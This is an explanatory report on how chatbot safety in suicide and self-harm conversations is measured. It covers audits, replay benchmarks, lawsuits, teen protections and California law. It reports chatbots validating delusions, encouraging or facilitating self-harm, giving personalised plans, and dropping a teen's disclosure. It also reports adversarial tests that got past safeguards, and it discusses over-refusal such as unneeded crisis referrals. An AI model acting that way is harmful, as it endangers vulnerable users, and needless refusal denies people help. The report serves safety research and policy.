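Whether one correct flag in eight is good enough depends on what the flag triggers. A helpline banner is a minor inconvenience to someone who doesn't need it, so a company can reasonably accept many false alarms to reach more people who do. Blocking a reply is worse because it may leave someone without an answer, and a message to a relative can damage trust or reveal something private.

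The more intrusive measures therefore need a second check, such as the staff review that ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature requires before it alerts anyone. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags above and only 5% of the false ones, about 72% of the resulting alerts would be correct. The alerts would cover about 13 of the 15 people at risk, one fewer than the filter had correctly flagged.

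## What do failure rates say about harm to real users?

A failure rate from an adversarial test can look like a measure of how many people a chatbot harms, but harm depends on two further quantities that such tests rarely measure. The failure rate under attack is how often a model replies unsafely when someone is trying to make it do so. Exposure is the share of people at risk who receive an unsafe reply in ordinary use. Effect is how much that reply raises their chance of coming to harm. Over any period:

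people harmed = people at risk × exposure × effect

This formula leaves out the failure rate under attack, which can be high when exposure is low. The adaptive test by Xu and colleagues drew unsafe replies from GPT-5.1 in more than 70% of cases, while newer models almost never endorsed suicide in Transluce's simulated crises. Multiplying an attack's success rate by a chatbot's number of users therefore gives a meaningless figure. Testing with attacks is still useful because some people in crisis try to get past safeguards themselves, and because developers can only fix failures they know about.

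### How a low rate becomes a large number

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and 1 in 1,000 of them shows signs of suicidal risk in a given week. If 0.5% of those people get an unsafe reply, that makes 500 cases a week, or 26,000 a year. A test of 200 realistic conversations would have a 37% chance of finding no failures. Someone at risk who talks to the chatbot once a week for 20 weeks has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply, if the weeks are independent.

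How many of these people come to harm depends on how much an unsafe reply raises their risk. The chatbot causes about 260 extra cases of serious harm a year if an unsafe reply raises the chance by one percentage point, and about three if it raises the chance by a hundredth of a point. Nobody has measured this effect, so the range of estimates would be very wide even if we knew exposure exactly. Halving exposure would halve the harm in either case, which gives developers a reason to reduce exposure without waiting for better evidence.

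### OpenAI's estimate of people at risk

A company that can read its own traffic can at least estimate the number of people at risk. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that this was about 1.2 million people a week, given roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. Some people will be counted in more than one week, so the yearly total is higher than 1.2 million but far below 52 times that number.

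To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside experts review its definitions, and used a detection system to find matches in real traffic. It calls the result an initial analysis that may change materially. Because these conversations are so rare, small detection errors have a large effect on the estimate. If the system wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 users, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. But the figure also leaves out people who only hint at what they are planning.

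Multiplying this estimate of 1.2 million people a week by the failure rate in OpenAI's tests does not give the number of people who receive bad replies. The updated GPT-5 fell short of the company's standards in 9% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Many of the replies that fell short may also have had only minor faults.

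OpenAI does report one result closer to exposure. It estimates that the share of replies about suicide and self-harm that missed its standards fell by 65% as it rolled out the new safeguards. But it doesn't give the starting rate. If each person counts once, a fall from 10% to 3.5% would leave about 42,000 of the 1.2 million people with a substandard reply each week, and a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave about 4,200. The definition of a bad reply is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

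### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues, who compared the mental-health chatbot Ash with OpenAI's models in their re-tests, also looked for missed risk in 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Reviewing real conversations comes much closer to measuring exposure than any simulated test does.

Ash has two layers of safeguards. The conversational model was trained on psychotherapy data and experts' annotations to detect risk and offer crisis resources, such as the 988 line. A separate filter reads only the user's messages. Its first stage flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then confirms or dismisses the flag. A confirmed flag brings up the crisis banner and puts the model's replies under closer monitoring for up to five turns.

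The researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share them. A judge model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI). When the judge flagged a conversation that the filter had missed, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement. A review required at least one flag in the four runs in September and at least three in December.

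| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge flagged possible risk | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Filter had caught it too | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The filter missed 80 genuine cases, and the model caught 77 of them. This is good evidence that one layer can catch what another misses when they work from different information. For example, the filter missed one user's references to self-harm, which made sense only in light of earlier messages, but the model recognized them and offered help. The filter alone would have done much worse, since it caught at most 85% of the genuine cases among the conversations the judge flagged.

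All three remaining cases involved NSSI without signs of suicidal intent. In one, the user made an ambiguous reference as the conversation ended. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no helpline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without offering resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. Stamatis and colleagues call these edge cases, and a clinician might reasonably see the last two as acceptable care.

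The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. Clinicians had dismissed 264 of those 800 as showing no risk, so the rate includes many conversations with nothing to miss. But the paper's methods section defines the rate as a share of the conversations that clinicians confirmed, which would give a figure ten times as high.

| Three failures out of | Failure rate |
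|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| 800 that the judge flagged | 0.38% |
| 536 that the judge flagged and clinicians did not dismiss | 0.56% |
| 80 that the filter missed and clinicians confirmed | 3.75% |

The last figure is the model's failure rate on cases the filter missed, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. If all 456 cases the filter caught were genuine, 0.56% is the fairest of the four figures for the system as a whole.

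Stamatis and colleagues describe 0.38% as a lower bound because clinicians never saw the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. If 1 in 1,000 of those contained a risk that Ash failed to address, there would be 19 more failures on top of the three. The stricter rule in December also kept some doubtful conversations from the clinicians, so that month's perfect result doesn't show that Ash had improved. But the audit sets a minimum only for the number of failures, not for the rate, because the true rate among people at risk could be lower if the judge missed many conversations that Ash handled well. That seems unlikely, since risk that is too subtle for the judge is probably harder for Ash to detect too.

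Clinicians could resolve much of this uncertainty by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If they read 3,000 and found no failures, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the full set of unflagged conversations contained no more than about 19.

The result does not transfer to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which have different models and filters and whose users mostly come for other reasons. Someone who opens Ash expects to talk about their mental health, while users of a general-purpose model may express the same distress in a request for help with homework or a short story. Users who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who don't. The audit counted a conversation as a success if crisis resources appeared anywhere in it, so it measured how often help was missing and did not check for dangerous content. Any company with a large chatbot could still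 run the same audit, preferably with clinicians and authors from outside the company.

### Replaying conversations that ended badly

Outsiders rarely have access to a random sample of conversations, but they can ask people who believe a chatbot harmed them for their chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined logs from 19 such people. The logs contained 391,562 messages, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

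These failures reached real people, but those people took part because something had gone wrong, so the 9.9% can't be used to estimate exposure among users in general. The same applies to *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which gathers 185 reports of harm. Such collections show what kinds of harm people experience, but they can't give a rate without a count of similar users who came to no harm.

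*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests other models on 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, selected from the logs of 18 such people. At each of the user's messages, the target model receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. A judge model scores the reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The software then discards the reply and moves on to the user's next message in the original record. The target model therefore responds to real messages from distressed people rather than the unconvincing prose of simulated users.

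Every model endorsed delusions and facilitated harm less often than the chatbots in the original records. This difference may not reflect progress, because even GPT-4o did better than the original records, most of which it had produced. It facilitated self-harm or violence in 6.7% of the relevant replies, compared with 11.7% in the originals. Moore and colleagues had picked these passages because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so a second attempt would probably look better even if nothing had changed. The app may also have made the original replies worse, for instance through its memory of earlier chats.

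Comparing models given the same replay is fairer. GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in under 1% of replies, compared with 6.7% for GPT-4o and 11.6% for a version of Grok 4.20. Among the models the paper singles out, GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm most often, in 63.2% of replies, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B did so in 5.0%. The other 36.8% of GPT-5.4's replies aren't necessarily all failures, because the score covers every message in a passage and some may not have called for discouragement.

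When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added. SIM-VAIL found that risk built up over simulated conversations, and this result suggests that the same happens in real ones. Tests limited to 20 messages may therefore underestimate failures among the heaviest users.

In the replay, the user's next message never responds to the target model's reply, so a good answer cannot change the conversation. The target model also has to continue from earlier replies, some of them harmful, that it might never have written. GPT-5.1, the judge in DelusionEval, uses instructions from the earlier study of chat logs. In that study, a different model using them matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time, and GPT-5.1 may do better or worse. Eighteen people are also too few to represent everyone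 who gets into difficulty with a chatbot. Moore and colleagues, whose funders include OpenAI and Google, warn that a strong score is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

### What happens after the reply

The least evidence is about how chatbot replies affect users. Zuromski and colleagues report that no prospective study has followed young people over time to examine how chatbots affect their suicide risk or whether they seek help. Tests usually treat a reply as good if it mentions a crisis line, as the Ash audit did, but such a reply may do little to help the user. In one set of interviews that Zuromski and colleagues cite, none of the adults who had used a chatbot in a crisis reported using the crisis line it suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing.

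Chatbots may also prevent harm. In one study, 3% of student users reported that an AI companion had stopped them from attempting suicide. This finding is self-reported and has no comparison group, but it means that using a chatbot could harm some people and protect others. Failure rates don't measure the protective effect.

The effect of an unsafe reply is the difference between what happened to the person who received it and what would have happened if the reply had been safe. No one can observe the second outcome. Comparing people who received unsafe replies with people who didn't would be misleading, because people already in greater danger probably ask riskier questions and keep asking for longer.

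Zuromski and colleagues propose following high-risk adolescents and asking them several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to. With consent, researchers could match these answers to the participants' chatbot conversations. Such a study could show whether suicidal thoughts tend to rise or fall after particular kinds of reply, but it couldn't prove that the replies caused the change. Researchers can't ethically assign anyone to unsafe replies, but they could randomly assign people to one of two responses that clinicians consider acceptable, such as a helpline number or a direct connection to a counsellor, and see which leads more people to human help.

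### The lawsuits

Some lawsuits claim directly that a chatbot harmed a user. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*, report the family's allegations that over thousands of exchanges ChatGPT became the boy's closest confidant, displaced his connections with his family, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and gave him information that he used. OpenAI denies responsibility. It said it was deeply saddened by his death and that its safeguards work best in short exchanges.

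More families have since sued. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026, so one judge handles them together. The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. In August 2026, the judge approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

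In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI argued that the suit duplicated one brought in state court for his mother's estate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge let both continue, partly because whether ChatGPT caused each death is a separate question. None of these rulings decides whether the allegations are true.

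In October 2026, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits, including one from the parents of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT reinforced troubling ideas about life and death over several months, had information about their son's age, and never alerted them after he brought up suicide. They also say that police investigators named long, personalised discussions with the chatbot as a contributing factor in his death. No court has yet examined the family's claims.

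The lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence than any test, because courts can order companies to hand over complete conversations and internal records. But suicide rarely has a single cause, and a verdict would apply a legal standard of proof to one person's case. The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of people affected, because some families never learn what a relative wrote to a chatbot, and others will sue over conversations that made no difference.

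### Does it matter that the information exists elsewhere?

Unsafe replies may have little effect on harm because much of the information chatbots withhold is already in libraries and on the web. If a person would have found the same facts within minutes, an unsafe reply adds little to the danger they were in. This argument correctly compares the chatbot with what the person would otherwise have done. It is strongest for general facts, such as the statistics in some of RAND's questions, which anyone can look up in a public report.

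The argument that the information is already available elsewhere is weaker for a person in crisis. If access to information works like access to physical means of self-harm, where even a delay can save a life, then how quickly and easily someone can get the information matters, as well as whether it exists.

The main reply to the argument is that chatbots personalise and organise what they provide. Someone using a search engine has to find, compare and apply pages written for other people, whereas a chatbot can do that work and fit the answer to what the user has disclosed. In tests, the Center for Countering Digital Hate obtained personalised plans from GPT-4o, and Schoene and Canca found two chatbots adapting dangerous information to the user. Nobody has measured how much danger this tailoring adds.

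People in online forums also personalise their responses by answering follow-up questions, and they sometimes encourage self-harm. But a person has to find a forum first, and its members may take hours to reply or may urge them to get help. A chatbot answers at once, and someone who uses it for schoolwork already has it open on their phone.

The argument from availability also applies only to information. The Raine complaint describes months of validation that "felt deeply personal", which a library can't provide. If a chatbot agrees with a person that their situation is hopeless, it doesn't matter that they could easily find the information it withheld by searching online. Personal responses can also help, because a chatbot that remembers what someone has said can suggest a particular friend to call, which a search page can't do.

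At present, a reply that repeats a published statistic and one that sets out a personal plan can each count as one failure, although the second is probably far more dangerous. Tests could reflect this difference by having a judge record whether an unsafe reply gave only general facts, adapted them to the user, or encouraged the user to act.

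## Can one general-purpose model be safe for everyone?

Schoene and Canca, whose 2025 tests showed chatbots disregarding a disclosure once the user gave another purpose, argue that one model open to everybody is unlikely to be safe for vulnerable people, resistant to malicious ones and useful to all at once. Keeping some information from people in danger requires strict safeguards, which will block others who need the same information for good reasons. They call achieving all three goals "extremely challenging, if not impossible" with the models of 2025, which leaves open the possibility that better technology could do it.

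A short calculation shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose a share q of the people who send a certain message are at risk. A full answer does each of them harm H, and a refusal costs each of the others a benefit B. If the model can't tell the senders apart, answering does more good than harm only when:

(1 − q) × B > q × H, which means q < B / (B + H)

If H is 1,000 times B, the model should refuse when more than about 1 in 1,000 senders is at risk. At that threshold, it refuses about 1,000 people for each person it protects. A more capable model may interpret the conversation better, but it can't use information that the conversation doesn't contain.

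The conflict is real but less absolute than this suggests. A model can give a partial answer, which reduces what legitimate users lose. In Schoene and Canca's tests, the user disclosed the intent at the start, so the chatbots had the information they needed. Their failures show that the safeguards were weak, but not that a safe general-purpose model is impossible. The claim that one is impossible depends on users who hide their intent. In Schoene and Canca's 2026 follow-up, chatbots failed more often with such users, which gives the claim some support.

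### Protection that is hard to undo

Schoene and Canca propose that when a user discloses a serious, imminent risk, this should trigger protection that is much harder to undo. The user could no longer get around it just by giving a new reason for the same request. They would apply this to suicide, self-harm, and threats such as partner violence and mass shootings. They point out that distraction and delay can let an impulsive crisis pass, so a safeguard may help even if someone could eventually get around it.

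Developers would need a standard for which statements trigger the protection and a rule for when, if ever, it ends. Schoene and Canca specify neither. If the protection never ended, false alarms would accumulate. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of users who were not at risk each week, and each week's errors were independent, about 41% of those users would be under protection after a year. At 0.1% a week, the figure would be about 5%. Real totals would probably be lower, because the same people would tend to set off the filter repeatedly. Permanent protection would also restrict people long after they had recovered.

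These drawbacks are much easier to accept if the protection is narrow. Someone flagged by mistake loses little if the model withholds only information about means of self-harm and helps with everything else, but far more if it refuses every sensitive subject.

OpenAI has adopted part of this idea for teenagers. Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* reports that the company's rules for users aged 13 to 17 apply even when a request is presented as fictional, historical or educational. But writing a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a tester on a 13-year-old's account described symptoms of psychosis and then took the disclosure back. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult, but also said it had removed the disclosure from its memory. This was a single conversation and wasn't about self-harm,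 but it included the kind of easy reversal that Schoene and Canca want to prevent.

They also raise the main objection to their proposal, that people can conceal their intent from the outset. Persistent protection does nothing in that case, and it might even encourage concealment if users learn that they lose access by being honest. The proposal would still protect people who say they are in danger, and some chatbots failed such people in 2025. It is therefore a sensible minimum, though it can't make a model safe for everyone.

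### Four remedies and their costs

A developer can apply stricter safeguards to all users, so nobody has to prove who they are, but the model will then refuse some requests it should answer. A 2025 California bill, AB 1064, shows how far this approach could go. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the bill would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other harms. No finite test can prove that a chatbot lacks that capability, so a strict reading might have kept general-purpose chatbots away from minors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and promised to work on another.

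More safeguards also don't necessarily reach the right people. Common Sense Media's psychiatrists judged that none of 30 test messages about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. Repeated unnecessary referrals may teach teenagers to ignore them.

Schoene and Canca suggest "credential-based user roles", which would limit some functions to people with the right credentials. This would help a nurse or a researcher, but a novelist or a worried parent has no credential to show. Checking a nurse's licence also wouldn't reveal whether the nurse is in crisis. And a company that checks credentials could create a record linking named people to sensitive questions.

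OpenAI predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals such as conversation topics and times of use. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025) credits the company with acknowledging a tension between teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy, and with committing to put safety first when they conflict. J, who advises companies on youth safety, thinks this framing can overlook designs that improve both safety and privacy. She also asks how accurate these predictions must be, given that a mistake could mean treating a 13-year-old as an adult.

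Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT would switch young teenagers with adult accounts to its teen version. The testers sent about 1,000 messages over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and talked about middle school and other parts of young teenagers' lives. ChatGPT acknowledged that a user was 13, but none of the accounts switched. ChatGPT's age prediction also uses how long an account has existed, so a week may have been too short. Adults mistaken for teenagers have to verify their age through an outside identity service.

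Schoene and Canca recommend safety mechanisms designed for a particular field, or limits on where companies deploy general-purpose models. Specialised products can respond in ways general chatbots usually don't. In Common Sense Media's tests of mental-health apps for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. To make such a call, the company must have the family's contact details, and the call could endanger a child whose parent is abusive.

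Specialised systems can also turn people away, as Ash did when it declined to answer harmless questions. Their main limitation is that they help only people who use them. Saltz and Leibowicz note that general-purpose chatbots remain the most widely used and are therefore the default support for many people in crisis. Some of those people won't follow a referral elsewhere.

**Continuous independent testing.** Schoene and Canca compare current practice to "whack-a-mole", in which developers fix each attack after somebody finds it, and call for tests as creative as real misuse. In *Youth AI Safety Institute*, Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media's head of AI assessments, compares such testing to the research and shared standards that made car seats and toys safer. Testing protects users only if developers act on the results. It also needs some agreement on what counts as a good reply, but Saltz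 and Leibowicz report that AI companies develop their safeguards largely in isolation, partly because of legal and competitive worries.

| Remedy | Cost in privacy | Help lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for everyone | Little, since nobody has to identify themselves | Over-refusal for all users |
| Verified role or age | Identity checks, or predictions from a user's behaviour | People without credentials, and adults taken for minors |
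| Purpose-built systems | Health information, and possible calls to family | People who don't move to the specialised system |
| Independent testing | Private messages, if auditors read real conversations | Little directly, but tests that count only harmful replies reward refusal |

A company can combine these measures. The general-purpose model should have strict limits on information about means of self-harm, because people in crisis already use it. Age or role checks make more sense for higher-risk features, where the benefit is more likely to justify the loss of privacy. Independent testing is necessary in any case, because without it nobody outside the company can tell whether the other measures work.

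### ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and product features, rather than a separate model, that OpenAI applies to accounts it believes belong to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media sent more than 4,000 messages before and after the launch. In October it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe version.

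Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental-health messages called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those 201 messages contained each element.

| Element of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
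| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as telling the user to act immediately | 88% | 78% |

On suicide and self-harm alone, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, while the share with any resource stayed at 88%. The organisation's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, covers all the mental-health topics and doesn't count a trusted adult as a resource. The rate of missed referrals rose from 23% before the launch to 26% after it, a difference of about six messages, which could easily be chance.

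A bigger change was that ChatGPT asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly all its replies to these messages contained a question, often to check whether the user was safe, but only 13% did afterwards. Clinicians rely on such questions to judge how urgent a situation is. The reviewers still found much of the content clinically sound, and in some areas better than before.

Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the comparison can't show that the teen features caused these changes. The organization also didn't measure how closely its raters agreed.

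OpenAI's most direct objection is to the finding that parents received no alerts during up to an hour of explicit conversation. Testers had used more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent account. OpenAI said the parental controls may not have been active yet, because accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the company also said a technical problem may have delayed messages.

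Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for more than three hours and others for less. It stands by its conclusion but doesn't say how many accounts were in each group, and the strength of the evidence depends on that. If twelve accounts had been linked for more than three hours, the absence of alerts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a system that catches up to 22% of such conversations. If only four had, it would be compatible with a system that catches up to 53%.

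The organisation concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes, because the four alerts it received came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Those accounts had probably also been linked for longer, so OpenAI's explanation could account for part of the pattern. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking new accounts and waiting a day before starting the conversation.

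Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a three-hour delay is a weakness. A parent may link the accounts because they are worried that evening, and OpenAI didn't mention the delay on its help page until after the testing. The explanation also doesn't affect the figures on referrals and questions, which don't depend on alerts.

Both organisations have interests here. Engadget reports that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests, and that the two organisations jointly proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots earlier in 2026 but later dropped it. OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings.

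### What the law requires

California has two laws that deal directly with chatbots and self-harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) is already in force. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and to publish details of that protocol. The protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. These requirements cover users of all ages. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

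SB 243 probably covers general-purpose chatbots, although it doesn't name them. It defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, including giving human-like responses, meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. ChatGPT has wider uses than these and can remember earlier conversations. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written before the governor signed the bill, also concludes that it could cover business chatbots that people can use for companionship. A court could still read the definition more narrowly.

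The law requires a protocol but sets no maximum failure rate. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Readers can't tell from that count how many people the chatbot missed unless they also know how many needed a referral, and a company could raise the count by referring everyone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that the law calls for "evidence-based methods" of identifying suicidal ideation without defining them.

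Newsom signed the second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). It uses the same definition of a companion chatbot. Naming it after a ChatGPT user suggests that lawmakers expected it to cover such products.

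The bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies either to determine users' ages by set methods or to give everyone the main protections for children. A company that admits children must have a crisis protocol for them that includes clear referrals. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent (unless that could seriously endanger the child), give the child a direct route to a crisis line, or do both. A company can therefore comply without ever alerting a parent. An earlier draft would have required an alert within 12 hours.

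The law also limits children's sessions to one hour by default and turns off memory of past conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Companies may still keep information necessary for a child's safety, so protection can continue after a disclosure. A chatbot may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless it is designed for that purpose and meets federal rules for medical devices and health privacy. Purpose-built systems could therefore offer children care that general-purpose models are not allowed to provide.

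Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027, but the law takes effect on 1 January and removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors. For the six months in between, children may therefore have fewer legal protections than they do now, though the crisis protocol for all users will remain.

Independent audits come even later. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) reports that existing chatbots need their first audit by January 2029 and another every two years. A major change requires an extra audit only if the company's own risk assessment finds that the change increases the risk to children. Models can get worse within months, as GPT-5.1 did on several of the self-harm tests, so an audit every two years can't replace continuous testing.

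The Future of Privacy Forum finds many of SB 243's themes in other states' chatbot legislation. J reported in September 2025 that European regulators had opened inquiries under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, into whether AI systems adequately protect children. An inquiry can lead to enforcement but doesn't itself set a standard for replies about self-harm.

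### Publishing a working attack

Researchers who find a way past a safeguard have to decide how much to publish. Other scientists can't check a result without knowing the method, and companies may find it easier to dismiss the finding. But a person in crisis could use a published, working attack on a self-harm safeguard to get dangerous information.

Schoene and Canca told OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic about their findings before publication, and the companies acknowledged receiving them. The public paper describes the general approach behind the strongest attacks but leaves out the prompts. Researchers can request full transcripts if an institutional review board, which checks research for ethical problems, has approved their work. Schoene and Canca hope to publish the complete version once the companies have fixed the weaknesses.

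This is a reasonable compromise, and sharing test material let Stamatis and colleagues repeat the experiment on newer models. But requiring ethics approval to protect the transcripts may exclude journalists and clinicians without access to a review board. It is also hard to tell when a weakness has been fixed, since a model can pass the original script and fail a new one built the same way.

Most readers need to know which models the researchers tested, how many attempts they made, how they defined failure and how often it occurred. They gain little from seeing the attack itself. Researchers can publish those details, withhold the attack, and let an independent group with controlled access confirm that it works.
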